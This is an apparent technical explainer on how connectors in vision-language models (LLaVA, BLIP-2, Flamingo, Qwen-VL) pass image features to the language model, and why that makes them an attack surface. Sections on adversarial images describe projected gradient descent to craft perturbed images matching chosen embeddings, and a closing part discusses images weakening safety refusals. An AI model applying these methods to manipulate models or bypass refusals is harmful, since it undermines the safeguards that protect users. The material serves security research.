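# Connectors in vision-language models as a security weak point: images optimised to match chosen embeddings

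## How an image reaches the language model: projections, Q-Formers and cross-attention

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most open models of this kind join two networks that were first trained separately, one on images and the other on text. A third part, usually far smaller than either, turns the image network's output into vectors that the language model can use. Researchers call this part the connector, though some call it a projector or adapter.

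Connectors matter for security because of an old weakness in image networks. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can move the network's output a long way, and someone who has the network's weights can choose the direction. An attacker might therefore alter the bicycle photograph so that the language model receives the vectors of another picture, or possibly those of a sentence the attacker picked. How feasible this is, and whether the connector is responsible when it works, depends on what the connector passes on and in what form, which varies considerably between designs.

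Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the path from image to answer as a composition of functions:

y = L(C(E(x)), q)

Here x is the image, E the vision encoder (the image network), C the connector, L the language model, q the user's question and y the answer. C has three common forms, each with a well-known early example. LLaVA, from 2023, uses a projection. BLIP-2, from the same year, uses a small transformer with learned queries. Flamingo, from 2022, uses cross-attention layers inside the language model, so the formula's nesting fits it only loosely. LLaVA is the newest and by far the simplest of the three, so this section starts with it.

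### Patches, vision encoders and tokens

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model looks up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors are called token embeddings. In Vicuna-7B, the language model inside the smaller LLaVA models, the table has 32,000 rows of 4096 numbers each, and the question about the bicycle's colour uses a handful of these rows. The sequence of vectors then passes through 32 layers. In each layer, every position takes in information from the positions before it through a weighted average called self-attention. The last layer yields probabilities for the next token.

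Images have no vocabulary of tokens, so the usual vision encoder, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into square patches of equal size. CLIP ViT-L/14, the encoder that LLaVA uses, takes patches of 14 by 14 pixels, so a photograph of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 rows of 24 patches, 576 in all. The encoder maps the 588 colour values in each patch (14 × 14 × 3) to a vector of 1024 numbers, then passes all the vectors through 24 layers. Self-attention in these layers lets each patch draw on all the others, not only on earlier ones as in the language model. In a photograph of a bicycle against a wall, the final vector for a patch with a few spokes in it therefore carries information about the wheel, the bicycle and probably the wall. This helps an attacker, because changing the pixels in one corner can shift the vectors for all the other patches.

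CLIP's makers, at OpenAI, trained the encoder together with a second network, a text encoder, on images paired with captions. Each network boils its input down to a single vector, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, trained an encoder of their own with the same loss and write it out. For a batch of N pairs, with tᵢ the vector of the i-th text and vᵢ that of the i-th image, both scaled to length one, half of the loss is

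−(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(β tᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β tᵢ·vⱼ) ]

where β is a learned scale. The other half exchanges the roles of text and image. The loss falls when a caption's dot product with its own image rises relative to its dot products with the other images in the batch. The space in which all these vectors lie is the joint embedding space, and "joint" promises less than one might think. The loss rewards a ranking. A caption has to be nearer to its own image than to other images, but nothing forces it to coincide with that image, and text vectors and image vectors can in fact occupy separate regions (the so-called modality gap).

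CLIP's joint space also summarises the whole image as a single vector. The connectors in LLaVA and BLIP-2 instead take the vectors for individual patches, from the encoder's last layer or the one before it. Two images could therefore be close together in CLIP's joint space while the language model receives different patch vectors for each.

### LLaVA: a single matrix, then a small network

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, connected CLIP to Vicuna with one trained matrix:

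H = W · E(x)

E(x) holds one vector of 1024 numbers per patch. W maps each vector to the width of a token embedding, which is 4096 numbers for Vicuna-7B, so W has about 4.2 million entries. W multiplies each patch's vector separately, so no information passes between patches at this step. Each resulting vector is a visual token. The original input size of 224 pixels gave 16 × 16 = 256 visual tokens.

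The visual tokens are then placed in the input sequence next to the token embeddings of the question. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives the shapes for the 13-billion-parameter version, whose language model is 5120 wide. The image becomes a 576 by 5120 block, the question becomes a block of the same width with one row per token, and the language model receives the two joined end to end. Its later layers apply the same arithmetic to rows from the connector and rows from the vocabulary table, which makes it seem plausible that an image could covertly carry text into the model. If an image could produce rows equal to the embeddings of "the bicycle is green", in the right order, the language model would process them exactly as it processes the typed words.

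LLaVA's training may not bring visual tokens close to any of these rows. In the first of its two stages, Liu and colleagues kept the encoder and the language model fixed and adjusted only W, on about 595,000 captioned images, to raise the probability that the language model assigns to the caption. In the second, they adjusted W and the language model together on conversations about images, while CLIP stayed fixed. They describe the first stage as aligning image features with the language model's word embeddings, and compare it to training a "visual tokenizer". But the loss measures only how well the language model predicts the caption, not how close a visual token is to any token embedding, so a visual token can lower the loss without matching any of the 32,000 rows.

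A matrix that maps 1024 numbers to 4096 can reach at most a 1024-dimensional slice of the 4096-dimensional space. No image can exactly match a token embedding outside that slice, and the nearest reachable point may be close or far.

The same group soon replaced the matrix. For LLaVA-1.5, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, used a perceptron with two layers (usually abbreviated MLP):

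H = W₂ · GELU(W₁ · E(x) + b₁) + b₂

GELU is a smooth function that acts on each number separately, leaving large positive values almost unchanged and pushing negative ones towards zero. With an encoder width of 1024 and a language-model width of 4096, W₁ has 1024 × 4096 = 4,194,304 entries, W₂ has 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216, and the two bias vectors add 8,192. The total is 20,979,712 parameters, which matches the "about 21M" that Wang and colleagues report. This is roughly 0.3 per cent of the size of a language model with seven billion parameters, and a sixth of the size of Vicuna's vocabulary table.

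W₂ is a square matrix with sides equal to the language model's width, so the connector's size depends strongly on that width. The same formula gives 31.5 million parameters for Vicuna-13B and 6.3 million for LLaMA-3.2-1B, which is 2048 wide. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also reports 6.3 million for LLaMA-3.2-1B.

When Liu and colleagues added their changes to the 7-billion-parameter model one at a time, the second layer helped a little, but most of the improvement came from other changes. On MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, adding question-answering data and a prompt that fixes the answer format raised the score from 809.6 to 1323.8. The two-layer connector then raised it to 1355.2. On GQA, another question-answering test, the new connector added half a point. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a recent overview, likewise attributes most of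 LLaVA's abilities with images to the tuning data and little to the architecture.

The two versions also differ little for an attacker. The second layer lets the reachable set curve through the 4096-dimensional space, but the set's dimension is still at most 1024.

LLaVA-1.5 also moved to the 336-pixel version of CLIP, so every image takes up 576 token positions in the sequence, as *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) both confirm. The question about the bicycle may take up only seven or eight positions of the same sequence.

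### BLIP-2: thirty-two queries

*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) compresses the image much more. It puts a transformer of 188 million parameters, called the Querying Transformer or Q-Former, between the image encoder and the language model. The Q-Former's input on the image side is a set of 32 vectors, called queries, of 768 numbers each. The queries are model parameters, so after training they are the same for every image. The content of the image enters them through cross-attention.

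Cross-attention works like self-attention, except that the vectors doing the averaging and the vectors being averaged come from different places. Let s be the current state of one query and zⱼ the encoder's vector for patch j. The layer computes a score for each patch,

scoreⱼ = (Q s) · (K zⱼ) / √d

and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights aⱼ that add up to one. The query then receives the weighted sum Σⱼ aⱼ V zⱼ. Q, K and V are learned matrices and d is the width of the vectors that the dot product compares. With the bicycle photograph, one query may end up with most of its weight on the patches around the frame, and another may spread it over the wall. Nobody assigns these roles. Training settles them, and they need not correspond to anything a person would name.

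The Q-Former starts from the weights of BERT-base, an older text model, and has a cross-attention layer in every second block. Between these layers, the 32 queries exchange information through self-attention. The output is 32 vectors of 768 numbers each, or about 24,600 numbers in total. For a 224-pixel image, CLIP ViT-L/14 produces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each (one for each of 256 patches and one for the whole image), or about 263,000 in total. Li and colleagues call this reduction a bottleneck and consider it an advantage because it limits the queries to information relevant to the text.

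Training again has two stages, but the first does not use the large language model. The Q-Former contains a text transformer that shares its self-attention layers with the queries, and Li and colleagues trained the two together on image-caption pairs with three objectives at once. The contrastive objective resembles CLIP's. It compares the caption's vector with each of the 32 query outputs, takes the highest similarity as the pair's score, and raises the scores of true pairs above those of mismatched ones. A mask keeps queries and text from attending to each other during this comparison. In the generation objective, the text transformer has to produce the caption without access to the image patches, so all its information about the image must come through the queries. The matching objective lets queries and text attend to each other freely and trains a classifier to decide whether the image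 and caption belong together.

In the second stage, Li and colleagues attached the language model. A single linear layer projects the 32 outputs to the width of that model's token embeddings, and the resulting vectors go before the text embeddings. The language model stays frozen, and only the Q-Former and the linear layer are trained, with the same kind of caption loss that LLaVA uses. The table of question-answering results lists 103 to 108 million trainable parameters for the complete systems, fewer than the 188 million in the Q-Former. The difference is presumably the text side's own vocabulary table and feed-forward layers, which the second stage does not use.

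Like LLaVA's, the language model in BLIP-2 thus receives visual tokens as rows in its input sequence, each the same width as a token embedding. Each row in LLaVA corresponds to a particular square of the photograph, though the encoder has mixed in information from elsewhere, whereas each of BLIP-2's 32 rows can draw on every patch and isn't tied to any one part of the photograph. BLIP-2's first training stage also teaches the Q-Former to compare a text vector with its own image outputs. Attacks on Q-Formers have used this text vector, which LLaVA's connector lacks.

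### Flamingo: cross-attention inside the language model

Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind published Flamingo before the other two designs, and it has the least in common with them. Its vision encoder is a convolutional network, NFNet-F6, with 435 million parameters. The network's last stage outputs a grid of feature vectors, which take the place of CLIP's patches. The encoder processes the bicycle photograph, resized to 320 pixels, and passes the resulting features to a module called the Perceiver Resampler.

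The resampler closely resembles the Q-Former. Its 64 learned vectors, each of width 1536, gather information from the grid through six layers of cross-attention, and it returns 64 vectors whatever the grid's size. This lets the same model take an image or several frames of video. The resampler has 194 million parameters in every version of Flamingo. Alayrac and colleagues call its outputs visual tokens, which can be confusing because they never enter the sequence of tokens that the language model processes.

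They enter from the side. Alayrac and colleagues took a language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, froze it, and inserted new layers between the existing ones. In a new layer the text positions do the querying. Each text position has a current vector h, the layer computes a weighted sum over the 64 resampler outputs R in the way described for BLIP-2, and it adds the result to h through a gate:

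h ← h + tanh(α) · CrossAttention(h, R)

A gated feed-forward layer follows. The scalar α starts at zero, and since tanh(0) = 0, the new layers contribute nothing at first and the model behaves like the original language model. Visual information enters gradually as training changes α. Removing the gate from the smallest version lowered the overall score from 70.7 to 66.5 and made training unstable. Alayrac and colleagues found that the gates opened at all depths during training, apparently more in the later layers, though they caution that the scale of the vectors before the gate may also vary with depth.

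These layers are anything but lightweight.

| Model | Frozen language model | New layers | Width | Parameters in the new layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-3B | 1.4 billion | 24 (one before every layer) | 2048 | 1.2 billion |
| Flamingo-9B | 7.1 billion | 10 (before every fourth) | 4096 | 1.6 billion |
| Flamingo-80B | 70 billion | 12 (before every seventh) | 8192 | 10 billion |

The connector in the largest Flamingo model has just over ten billion parameters, more than all of LLaVA-1.5-7B. People who describe connectors as a tiny part of the system are thinking of projections.

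A marker holds the image's place in the text. It is an ordinary token with the same embedding for every image, so nothing in the input sequence depends on what the image shows. In cross-attention, a mask lets each text position attend only to the most recent image before it. Information from earlier images can reach that position only through the language model's self-attention.

The attack that LLaVA's design suggests, an image whose visual tokens match the embeddings of chosen words, therefore has no direct counterpart in Flamingo, which does not place image vectors in the language model's input sequence. The resampler outputs are 1536 wide and the token embeddings are 2048, 4096 or 8192 wide, so the distance between them cannot be measured. The design is still not safe, because an altered image can change the 64 resampler outputs, and through them the vectors at every text position that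 attends to them and eventually the answer. An attacker would need a different target, such as the resampler outputs of another picture or the wording of the answer.

### What recent open models use

Current connectors largely follow LLaVA's approach, with an added step that merges neighbouring patches. In *LLaVA-UHD v4*, Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) name two families that dominate current designs: resamplers with learned queries, which descend from the Q-Former and Flamingo's resampler, and MLPs that first merge neighbouring patches. Neither family requires new attention layers inside the language model.

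Higher-resolution images produce more patches, and merging reduces the number of visual tokens that result. In InternVL3.5-14B, a typical case, the encoder takes images of 448 by 448 pixels and produces a 32 by 32 grid of vectors, according to *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026). The model then merges each two-by-two block into one, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens instead of 1024. *Script* (2025) describes an earlier model in the family with the same arrangement of vision transformer, MLP and language model, which its successor kept. Models that split a large image into several views increase the number of tokens instead. In the configuration described in *Don't Ask the LLM*, LLaVA-NeXT, the successor to LLaVA-1.5, can send up to five groups of 576 visual tokens, or 2880 in total, for a single image.

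It is hard to tell from published models which connector is better, because the models differ in data, encoder and language model. Fang and colleagues held these constant, training both kinds of connector with SigLIP 2 as the encoder, Qwen3 as the language model and equal numbers of visual tokens. They then averaged the scores on eight benchmarks. With fourfold compression and eight million training examples, the MLP scored 71.73 and the resampler 64.80. With sixteenfold compression and sixteen million examples, the gap narrowed to 70.81 against 70.39, and the MLP led in every setting between. Fang and colleagues attribute the MLP's advantage to spatial layout. A merged block still corresponds to a region of the picture, while the resampler's queries have to learn from data where things are. They rule out capacity as the explanation, because the resampler had more parameters in the settings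 where it lost by the most.

Alayrac and colleagues had found the reverse in 2022. When they replaced Flamingo's resampler with an MLP under the same parameter budget, the overall score dropped from 70.7 to 66.6. The two results need not conflict, because Flamingo's connector feeds into cross-attention layers in a frozen language model, while Fang and colleagues' connector feeds into the input sequence.

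Other recent designs are harder to classify. The C-Abstractor, which *Rethinking Projector Training* includes as a high-capacity alternative, is a connector that mixes information between patches and cuts 576 vectors to 144. It has 120.2 million parameters, compared with 6.3 million for the two-layer MLP connecting the same pair of networks. Fang and colleagues' final model does part of its compression inside the vision encoder, after the sixth layer, and the rest in the MLP. This makes it unclear where the encoder ends and the connector begins, so any claim that the connector in particular is weak becomes harder to test. Other models, which Wang and colleagues call native unified models, have no connector. They turn every kind of input into tokens in a common space and process them in one network.

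### Three things called a text embedding

Attack papers often report that an image's representation approached "the text embedding". That phrase has at least three meanings, and a result for one isn't evidence about the others.

A text embedding can mean the output of CLIP's text encoder, which is one vector for a whole text, whether that text is "a green bicycle" or a full sentence. The vector lies in CLIP's joint embedding space, which has 768 dimensions for CLIP ViT-L/14. The text vector from BLIP-2's first training stage is of the same general kind but lies in a different space. LLaVA does not use CLIP's text encoder, and its language model never receives a vector of this kind.

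It can also mean the language model's input token embeddings, which are the rows of the vocabulary table. A text then corresponds to a sequence of vectors, one for each token, and in Vicuna-7B each vector has 4096 numbers. A token's row does not depend on context, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Visual tokens in LLaVA and BLIP-2 enter the language model at the same level as these embeddings, so comparing the two is at least well defined.

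It can also mean hidden states, the vectors inside the language model after one or more layers. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) uses a lower index for a vector's position in the sequence and an upper index for its layer, so layer zero would be the input and each higher layer would have its own set of vectors. The hidden state for "bank" depends on the words before it and on any image earlier in the sequence. In Flamingo, the language model combines text vectors with image content only at the level of hidden states.

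Confusing the first sense with the second is easy to catch, because a vector of 768 numbers does not fit where the model expects 4096. It is harder to notice when somebody confuses token embeddings with hidden states, because both have the same width and comparing a visual token with the wrong one produces no error message. An experiment may find that the visual tokens of an altered image are far from the token embeddings of the target text, but the image may still produce hidden states in the tenth layer that resemble those of the text, and the language model may answer accordingly. Conversely, an image may match the text "a green bicycle" very well in CLIP's joint space, yet the language model may describe a red one because it works from the patch vectors.

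### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image x plus a perturbation δ computed to change a model's output. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. In most work on images, the norm ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any single colour value. These values are commonly stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by at most 8. On a photograph, this usually looks like faint noise, if it is visible at all.

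To find δ, the attacker writes down a loss J that is small when the attack has succeeded and then lowers it step by step. The standard method is projected gradient descent:

xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ − η · sign(∇J(xₖ)) ]

The gradient ∇J shows whether raising each colour value of the current image xₖ would raise or lower the loss. Only the sign of the gradient is used, so every value moves by the same small step η, whatever the gradient's magnitude. The projection Π then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original image or outside the valid range. After many such steps, the image still looks like the bicycle against its wall. The method finds a low value of J, but not necessarily the lowest, or one low enough to matter.

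The attack uses the same kind of computation as training, but it adjusts the image while holding the network's weights fixed. Any connector that gradients can flow through during training also lets them flow back to the pixels. This includes projections, Q-Formers and cross-attention.

Everything specific to an attack is in the loss J. An attacker who wants the model to describe the bicycle as a tractor can define this loss at any of three points. It can measure the distance between E(x) and the encoder's output for a photograph of a tractor, or the distance between C(E(x)) and a chosen set of visual tokens. It can also use the probability that the language model assigns to the answer "a tractor". In the first two cases the attacker has a target embedding. It is a picture target if it is computed from another image, even one that shows written words, and a text target if it is computed from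 a text.

Picture targets and text targets do not seem equally easy to match. An image of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values. LLaVA-1.5-7B turns it into 576 × 4096 visual-token entries, about 2.36 million, or seven for every colour value the attacker controls. The attacker therefore cannot produce an arbitrary set of entries by choosing pixels. The picture from which a picture target was taken matches it exactly, so the open question is how close the attacker can get within the budget. A text target may have no exact match, even without the budget limit. Experiments are needed to show how much this matters in practice, since an approximate match may be enough for an attack to succeed.

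A white-box attack uses the gradients of the target model, so the attacker needs its weights. A transfer attack computes the image on one model and then uses it on another, in the hope that the second reacts similarly. Some attacks fall between the two, and these matter a great deal for connectors. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP frozen throughout LLaVA's training, and CLIP is public, so anyone who downloads it can compute the exact gradients of LLaVA's vision encoder without having LLaVA's connector or language model. Showing LLaVA an image computed on CLIP alone is formally a transfer attack, but LLaVA contains the same encoder that the attacker used to compute the image.

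Suppose such an attack succeeds fully, and the altered bicycle image produces the same patch vectors as the tractor image. The connector computes its output only from those vectors, so whether it is a matrix, a two-layer MLP, a Q-Former or a resampler, it gives the language model the same input for both images. A better connector could not prevent this, because the difference between the images is lost before the connector runs.

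## How much training connectors get, and what misalignment remains

If an altered image reproduces another picture's patch vectors, any connector will give the same output for both, however much training it had. Training might matter more for attacks that aim at the connector's own output. A connector trained on a few hundred thousand captions has processed only a small part of what an image encoder can produce, so one could expect it to behave erratically on the rest. This argument could be made about LLaVA-1.5, for which Wang and colleagues quote 0.6 million pretraining examples and 0.7 million instruction examples. By comparison, CLIP's two encoders learned from 400 million image-text pairs.

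The argument is out of date about how much data connectors are trained on, and there is little evidence that more data would make them harder to exploit.

### Training data and frozen parts

The training amounts below come from the developers' own papers. The image version of Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model family, uses cross-attention layers much like Flamingo's. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL are open models from Alibaba with MLP connectors. *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) report their figures.

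| Model and stage | Data | Parts in training | Frozen parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million image-text pairs | both encoders | none |
| LLaVA-1.5, stage 1 | 558,000 captioned images | connector | encoder, language model |
| LLaVA-1.5, stage 2 | 665,000 instruction examples | connector, language model | encoder |
| BLIP-2, both stages | 129 million captioned images | Q-Former and queries, plus a linear layer in stage 2 | encoder, language model |
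| Flamingo | 2.1 billion image-text pairs, 43 million web pages, 27 million video clips | resampler, cross-attention layers | encoder, language model |
| Llama 3 with images | about 6 billion image-text pairs | cross-attention layers, encoder | language model |
| Qwen2.5-VL, stage 1 | 1.5 trillion tokens | encoder | language model |
| Qwen2.5-VL, stages 2 and 3 | 2.6 trillion tokens | encoder, language model | none |
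| Qwen3-VL, stage 0 | 67 billion tokens | connector | encoder, language model |
| Qwen3-VL, later stages | about 1 trillion tokens in stage 2 alone | all parts from stage 1 on | none in stage 1 |

The Qwen2.5-VL report lists only the encoder and the language model as trained parts. "Encoder" here presumably includes the connector, since a connector with random weights would make the first stage useless. *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (2023) points out that one Q-Former from BLIP-2's first stage can later serve several language models.

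The table mixes units, but they can be roughly converted. At 576 visual tokens per image, LLaVA-1.5's first stage used about 320 million visual tokens. Qwen3-VL's connector-only stage used roughly two hundred times as many tokens, though that count includes text, and later stages trained the connector further. Flamingo's and Llama 3's connectors were trained on more image-text pairs than CLIP was. The connectors in LLaVA-1.5 and its relatives get little training data, but this isn't true of connectors in general. It still matters because so much of the attack research uses these models.

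More data might not have helped LLaVA. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) trained three-layer MLP connectors between frozen encoders and frozen language models. For the pairing of CLIP with OLMo-7B, an open language model, they saved the connector at several points in training and measured the share of visual tokens that had a nearest neighbour among text vectors that described the picture. After 800 examples the share was 12 per cent, which they regard as close to random. After 8,000 it was 67 per cent in the language model's first two layers and 17 per cent in the deeper layers they checked. After 48,000 it was 75 per cent in all the layers they checked, and another 48,000 examples brought no gain (71 per cent). A single matrix in place of the MLP did equally well.

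So a connector of this kind learns a usable alignment from less than a tenth of the images used in LLaVA-1.5's first stage. The long captions, averaging 167 words, probably helped. An MLP connector also needs fewer images because it applies the same weights to every patch, so each image supplies hundreds of input vectors.

None of this measures resistance to attack. A connector can align well on ordinary photographs and still be easy to steer with altered ones. Well-trained image classifiers are known to have the same weakness. A direct test would train one connector on half a million, five million and fifty million images and attack each version with the same budget. Krojer and colleagues did not attack their models, but their result makes it hard to attribute any remaining misalignment in LLaVA-1.5 to a shortage of captions.

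### What the loss rewards

The better explanation lies in the training objective. For a caption with tokens y₁ to y_T and an image x, the connector's loss is

−Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where the sum runs over the caption's tokens only, and the image serves as context. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Auto-regressive Modeling via Visual Tokens*, describe this as the standard practice.

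When a connector is trained on the bicycle photograph with the caption "a red bicycle against a wall", the gradient reaches the visual tokens through the attention layers, where caption positions draw on them. Two connectors that produce quite different visual tokens have the same loss if the language model assigns the same probabilities to the caption. A visual token equal to the embedding of "bicycle" might give a low loss, but the loss doesn't favour it over other tokens that lead to the same probabilities. Krojer and colleagues retrained a connector with a different random seed and found that the share of interpretable tokens hardly changed, but on average only 2.5 of the five nearest neighbours stayed the same.

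The loss is nearly indifferent to a visual token's length, too. In the language models that LLaVA and its successors use, each sublayer rescales its input to a standard length before processing it, then adds the result to the unscaled vector:

h ← h + F(norm(h))

Doubling the length of h doesn't change F's input, so the update is half as large relative to h. A very long visual token therefore passes through the layer almost unchanged, but later positions that attend to it still receive a vector of ordinary size. Nothing in this computation pushes the visual token's length towards that of a token embedding.

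Visual tokens become somewhat word-like as a by-product of predicting descriptions. When Krojer and colleagues replaced captioning with a task whose only answers were "top" and "bottom", the share of interpretable tokens dropped by 34 percentage points, and none of the captioning model's nearest neighbours appeared. The few words still found were generic, such as "upper" and "background".

Peng and colleagues added a loss at the image positions. An extra linear layer turned each visual token into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, and the language model learned to predict that distribution. They kept the connector fixed during this stage, so the added loss changed the language model but not the visual tokens it received.

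### Where visual tokens lie

Visual tokens are much longer than text vectors. In all nine pairings of encoder and language model that Krojer and colleagues trained, the lengths differed, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. With LLaMA-3 and Qwen2, some visual tokens had lengths above 100,000, while with OLMo the maximum was around 1,000. The extra length is spread evenly over the vector's entries.

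The length of the visual token vectors seems to affect how the language model processes them. In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) multiplied the visual tokens by 0.01 before they entered the language model. The early layers then transformed them much as they transform text, and the model understood images worse. Fan and colleagues conclude that the connector makes the tokens long so that they bypass the early layers. But the model may have understood images worse simply because any trained model performs worse on inputs a hundred times shorter than those it learned from.

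Visual and language tokens also differ in how similar their directions are. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *A More Word-like Image Tokenization for MLLMs*, measured the cosine similarity between tokens of the same kind. Language tokens averaged 0.04, so they point in nearly unrelated directions, while visual tokens from an MLP connector averaged 0.38. The higher similarity starts in the vision encoder, where the similarity between patches of one image rises steeply in the last layers, and Lee and colleagues think the connector preserves it.

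The most intuitive measurement is to find the nearest entry in the vocabulary table for each visual token. Peng and colleagues did this in 2024 and found some relation between the words and the image patches. Fan and colleagues quantified the relation using photographs in which people had marked and labelled the objects. For each visual token inside an object's frame, they checked whether the object's label was among the five nearest vocabulary entries. This was true of about 2 per cent of these tokens at the language model's input. The share rose to about 10 per cent after the seventh layer and stayed there.

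Fan and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of visual tokens carry nothing specific to the image. Some of these are nearly identical in every photograph, and their nearest vocabulary entries are fragments such as "igh" and "jav". A larger group, about 30 per cent of all visual tokens, lies far from the text embeddings and receives little attention. Removing that group from LLaVA-1.5-7B raised its average benchmark score from 52.7 to 53.7, whereas removing an equal number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1. An attacker who minimises the average distance over all 576 visual tokens therefore uses part of the perturbation budget on positions that the language model barely uses, and the average distance does not reliably predict how similar the model's answers will be.

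Krojer and colleagues report a much higher match with the vocabulary. From the input layer on, 34 to 62 per cent of visual tokens counted as interpretable with OLMo, 20 to 50 per cent with LLaMA-3, and under 20 per cent with Qwen2. Most of the gap between these figures and Fan and colleagues' 2 per cent comes from the criterion. Krojer and colleagues gave GPT-5 the picture and the five nearest words, and a token passed if one word fitted the patch, was conceptually related to it, or described something elsewhere in the image. For a patch of the bicycle's wheel, "round", "riding" or "wall" would pass, while Fan and colleagues would have required "bicycle". GPT-5 agreed with human annotators reasonably well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement). But a barely trained connector still scored 12 per cent, which shows how lenient the criterion is.

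The vocabulary table is also an unreliable way to interpret visual tokens. According to *Process then Retrieve* (2026), even an ordinary word such as "ocean" has only a limited set of sensible neighbours in the table. Below a certain similarity, the remaining entries are meaningless fragments, all about equally close. A visual token whose nearest entries are nonsense may therefore have a clear meaning that the table can't express.

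*LatentLens* replaces the vocabulary table with hidden states. Krojer and colleagues ran about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stored the vectors of the words in context at eight layers. They then looked for each visual token's nearest neighbours among these vectors. A patch of a church tower, for example, matched "clocks" in "large tower with gold clocks". Averaged over 15 models and all layers, 68 per cent of visual tokens were interpretable this way, against 32 per cent with the vocabulary table. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, the averages were between 55 and 62 per cent.

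Unexpectedly, visual tokens at the input resembled text vectors from the middle of the language model, often from layer 8 or 16, more than those from the early layers. They then changed rather little as they passed through the model. With a frozen language model, their cosine similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 as far as the middle layers, while for text it often fell below 0.4 by the fourth layer. *Process then Retrieve* likewise finds that visual tokens are organised by meaning from the start, whereas text tokens become so gradually. The encoder has already mixed each patch with its surroundings, but text tokens enter the language model without such processing.

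Fan and colleagues tested the idea by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B so that visual tokens skip the early layers. When the tokens entered at layer 5, the average score was 53.3, compared with 52.7 for the normal model. The score fell to 51.3 when they entered at layer 10.

These results suggest that an attacker would find it hard to make an image's visual tokens match rows of the vocabulary table. The visual tokens of ordinary photographs differ greatly from those rows in length and usually in direction, yet the language model can still use them. An image whose visual tokens matched the rows for "the bicycle is green" would have to be unlike any image the connector was trained on. But when Krojer and colleagues showed a model an image containing rendered text, the best contextual matches were exactly the words in the picture. Visual tokens in the form the connector normally produces can evidently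 represent specific words.

Reading a visual token as a word gives little evidence of what the model will do with it. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not study whether the interpretations affect the model's answers.

### The modality gap

Researchers usually describe the distance between image vectors and text vectors as a modality gap. Liang and colleagues introduced the measure in 2022, in *Mind the Gap*, for CLIP and similar models. With xᵢ and yᵢ the embeddings of n matching images and texts, all of length one, the gap is the difference between the two averages:

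Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ − (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ

In CLIP, Δ is not close to zero, which means the two groups occupy different regions. Liang and colleagues traced this partly to the networks' initial weights. A network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two such networks produce different cones. Contrastive training, which rewards only a ranking, then largely preserves the separation.

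That gap is in CLIP's joint embedding space. LLaVA's connector takes patch vectors from the encoder and is trained with a different loss, so the separation between its visual tokens and the token embeddings is a different quantity and has a different cause. One can compute Δ there too, but the vectors no longer have equal norms, and the larger norms of the visual tokens may account for much of the result.

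*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "modality gap", but defines it as the drop in accuracy when pictures replace some of the words in a question. That drop can be large or small regardless of how well a model's image and text vectors overlap.

### Does the gap make models less safe?

The geometric gap may affect security. Developers mostly use text to train language models to refuse harmful requests. If visual tokens lie outside the region where the model learned to refuse, even a picture that nobody has manipulated might weaken the refusal. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models with a larger gap are less safe.

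They measured the gap with the Modality Integration Rate (MIR), which compares visual and text vectors at every layer k of the language model:

MIR = log Σₖ FID( ω(αₖ fₖᵛ), ω(αₖ fₖᵗ) )

Here fₖᵛ and fₖᵗ are the visual and text vectors at layer k, ω removes outliers, and αₖ scales the vectors so that those of the text have an average length of one. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, treats each group as a cloud with mean μ and covariance Σ and computes

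‖μᵥ − μₜ‖² + Tr( Σᵥ + Σₜ − 2(ΣᵥΣₜ)^½ )

It therefore reflects differences in the clouds' shape as well as their position. The same αₖ multiplies both groups, so the extra length of the visual tokens remains in the result. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yang and colleagues also found that distances between visual and text tokens were more than thirty times those between text tokens. The visual tokens' extra length may explain much of this gap too.

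The safety measure was the unsafe rate, the share of answers that a separate judge model labelled harmful. The prompts were 750 harmful requests from the HADES benchmark, each paired with a related photograph from the web. Across five models, the unsafe rate after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.71 with MIR after fine-tuning and 0.78 with MIR before it. The two MIR measurements had a correlation of 0.93 with each other.

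These correlations are strong, but they come from only five models. With that few, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of 0.71 or stronger, in either direction, nearly one time in five. The appendix lists MIR values for two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, two of LLaVA-1.5-13B, and ShareGPT4V, which has the same architecture but different training data. The two versions of each LLaVA size share one pretraining stage, so the data points are not independent and include only three distinct values of the gap before fine-tuning. The five models also differ in size and fine-tuning method, either of which could affect safety directly.

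The same list shows that the amount of training data doesn't determine the gap by itself. The 7B and 13B models learned from the same captions, yet their gaps before fine-tuning were 3.35 and 2.69. ShareGPT4V has higher-quality captions, and Yang and colleagues trained it on only a quarter of its data to save cost. Its gap was 2.48.

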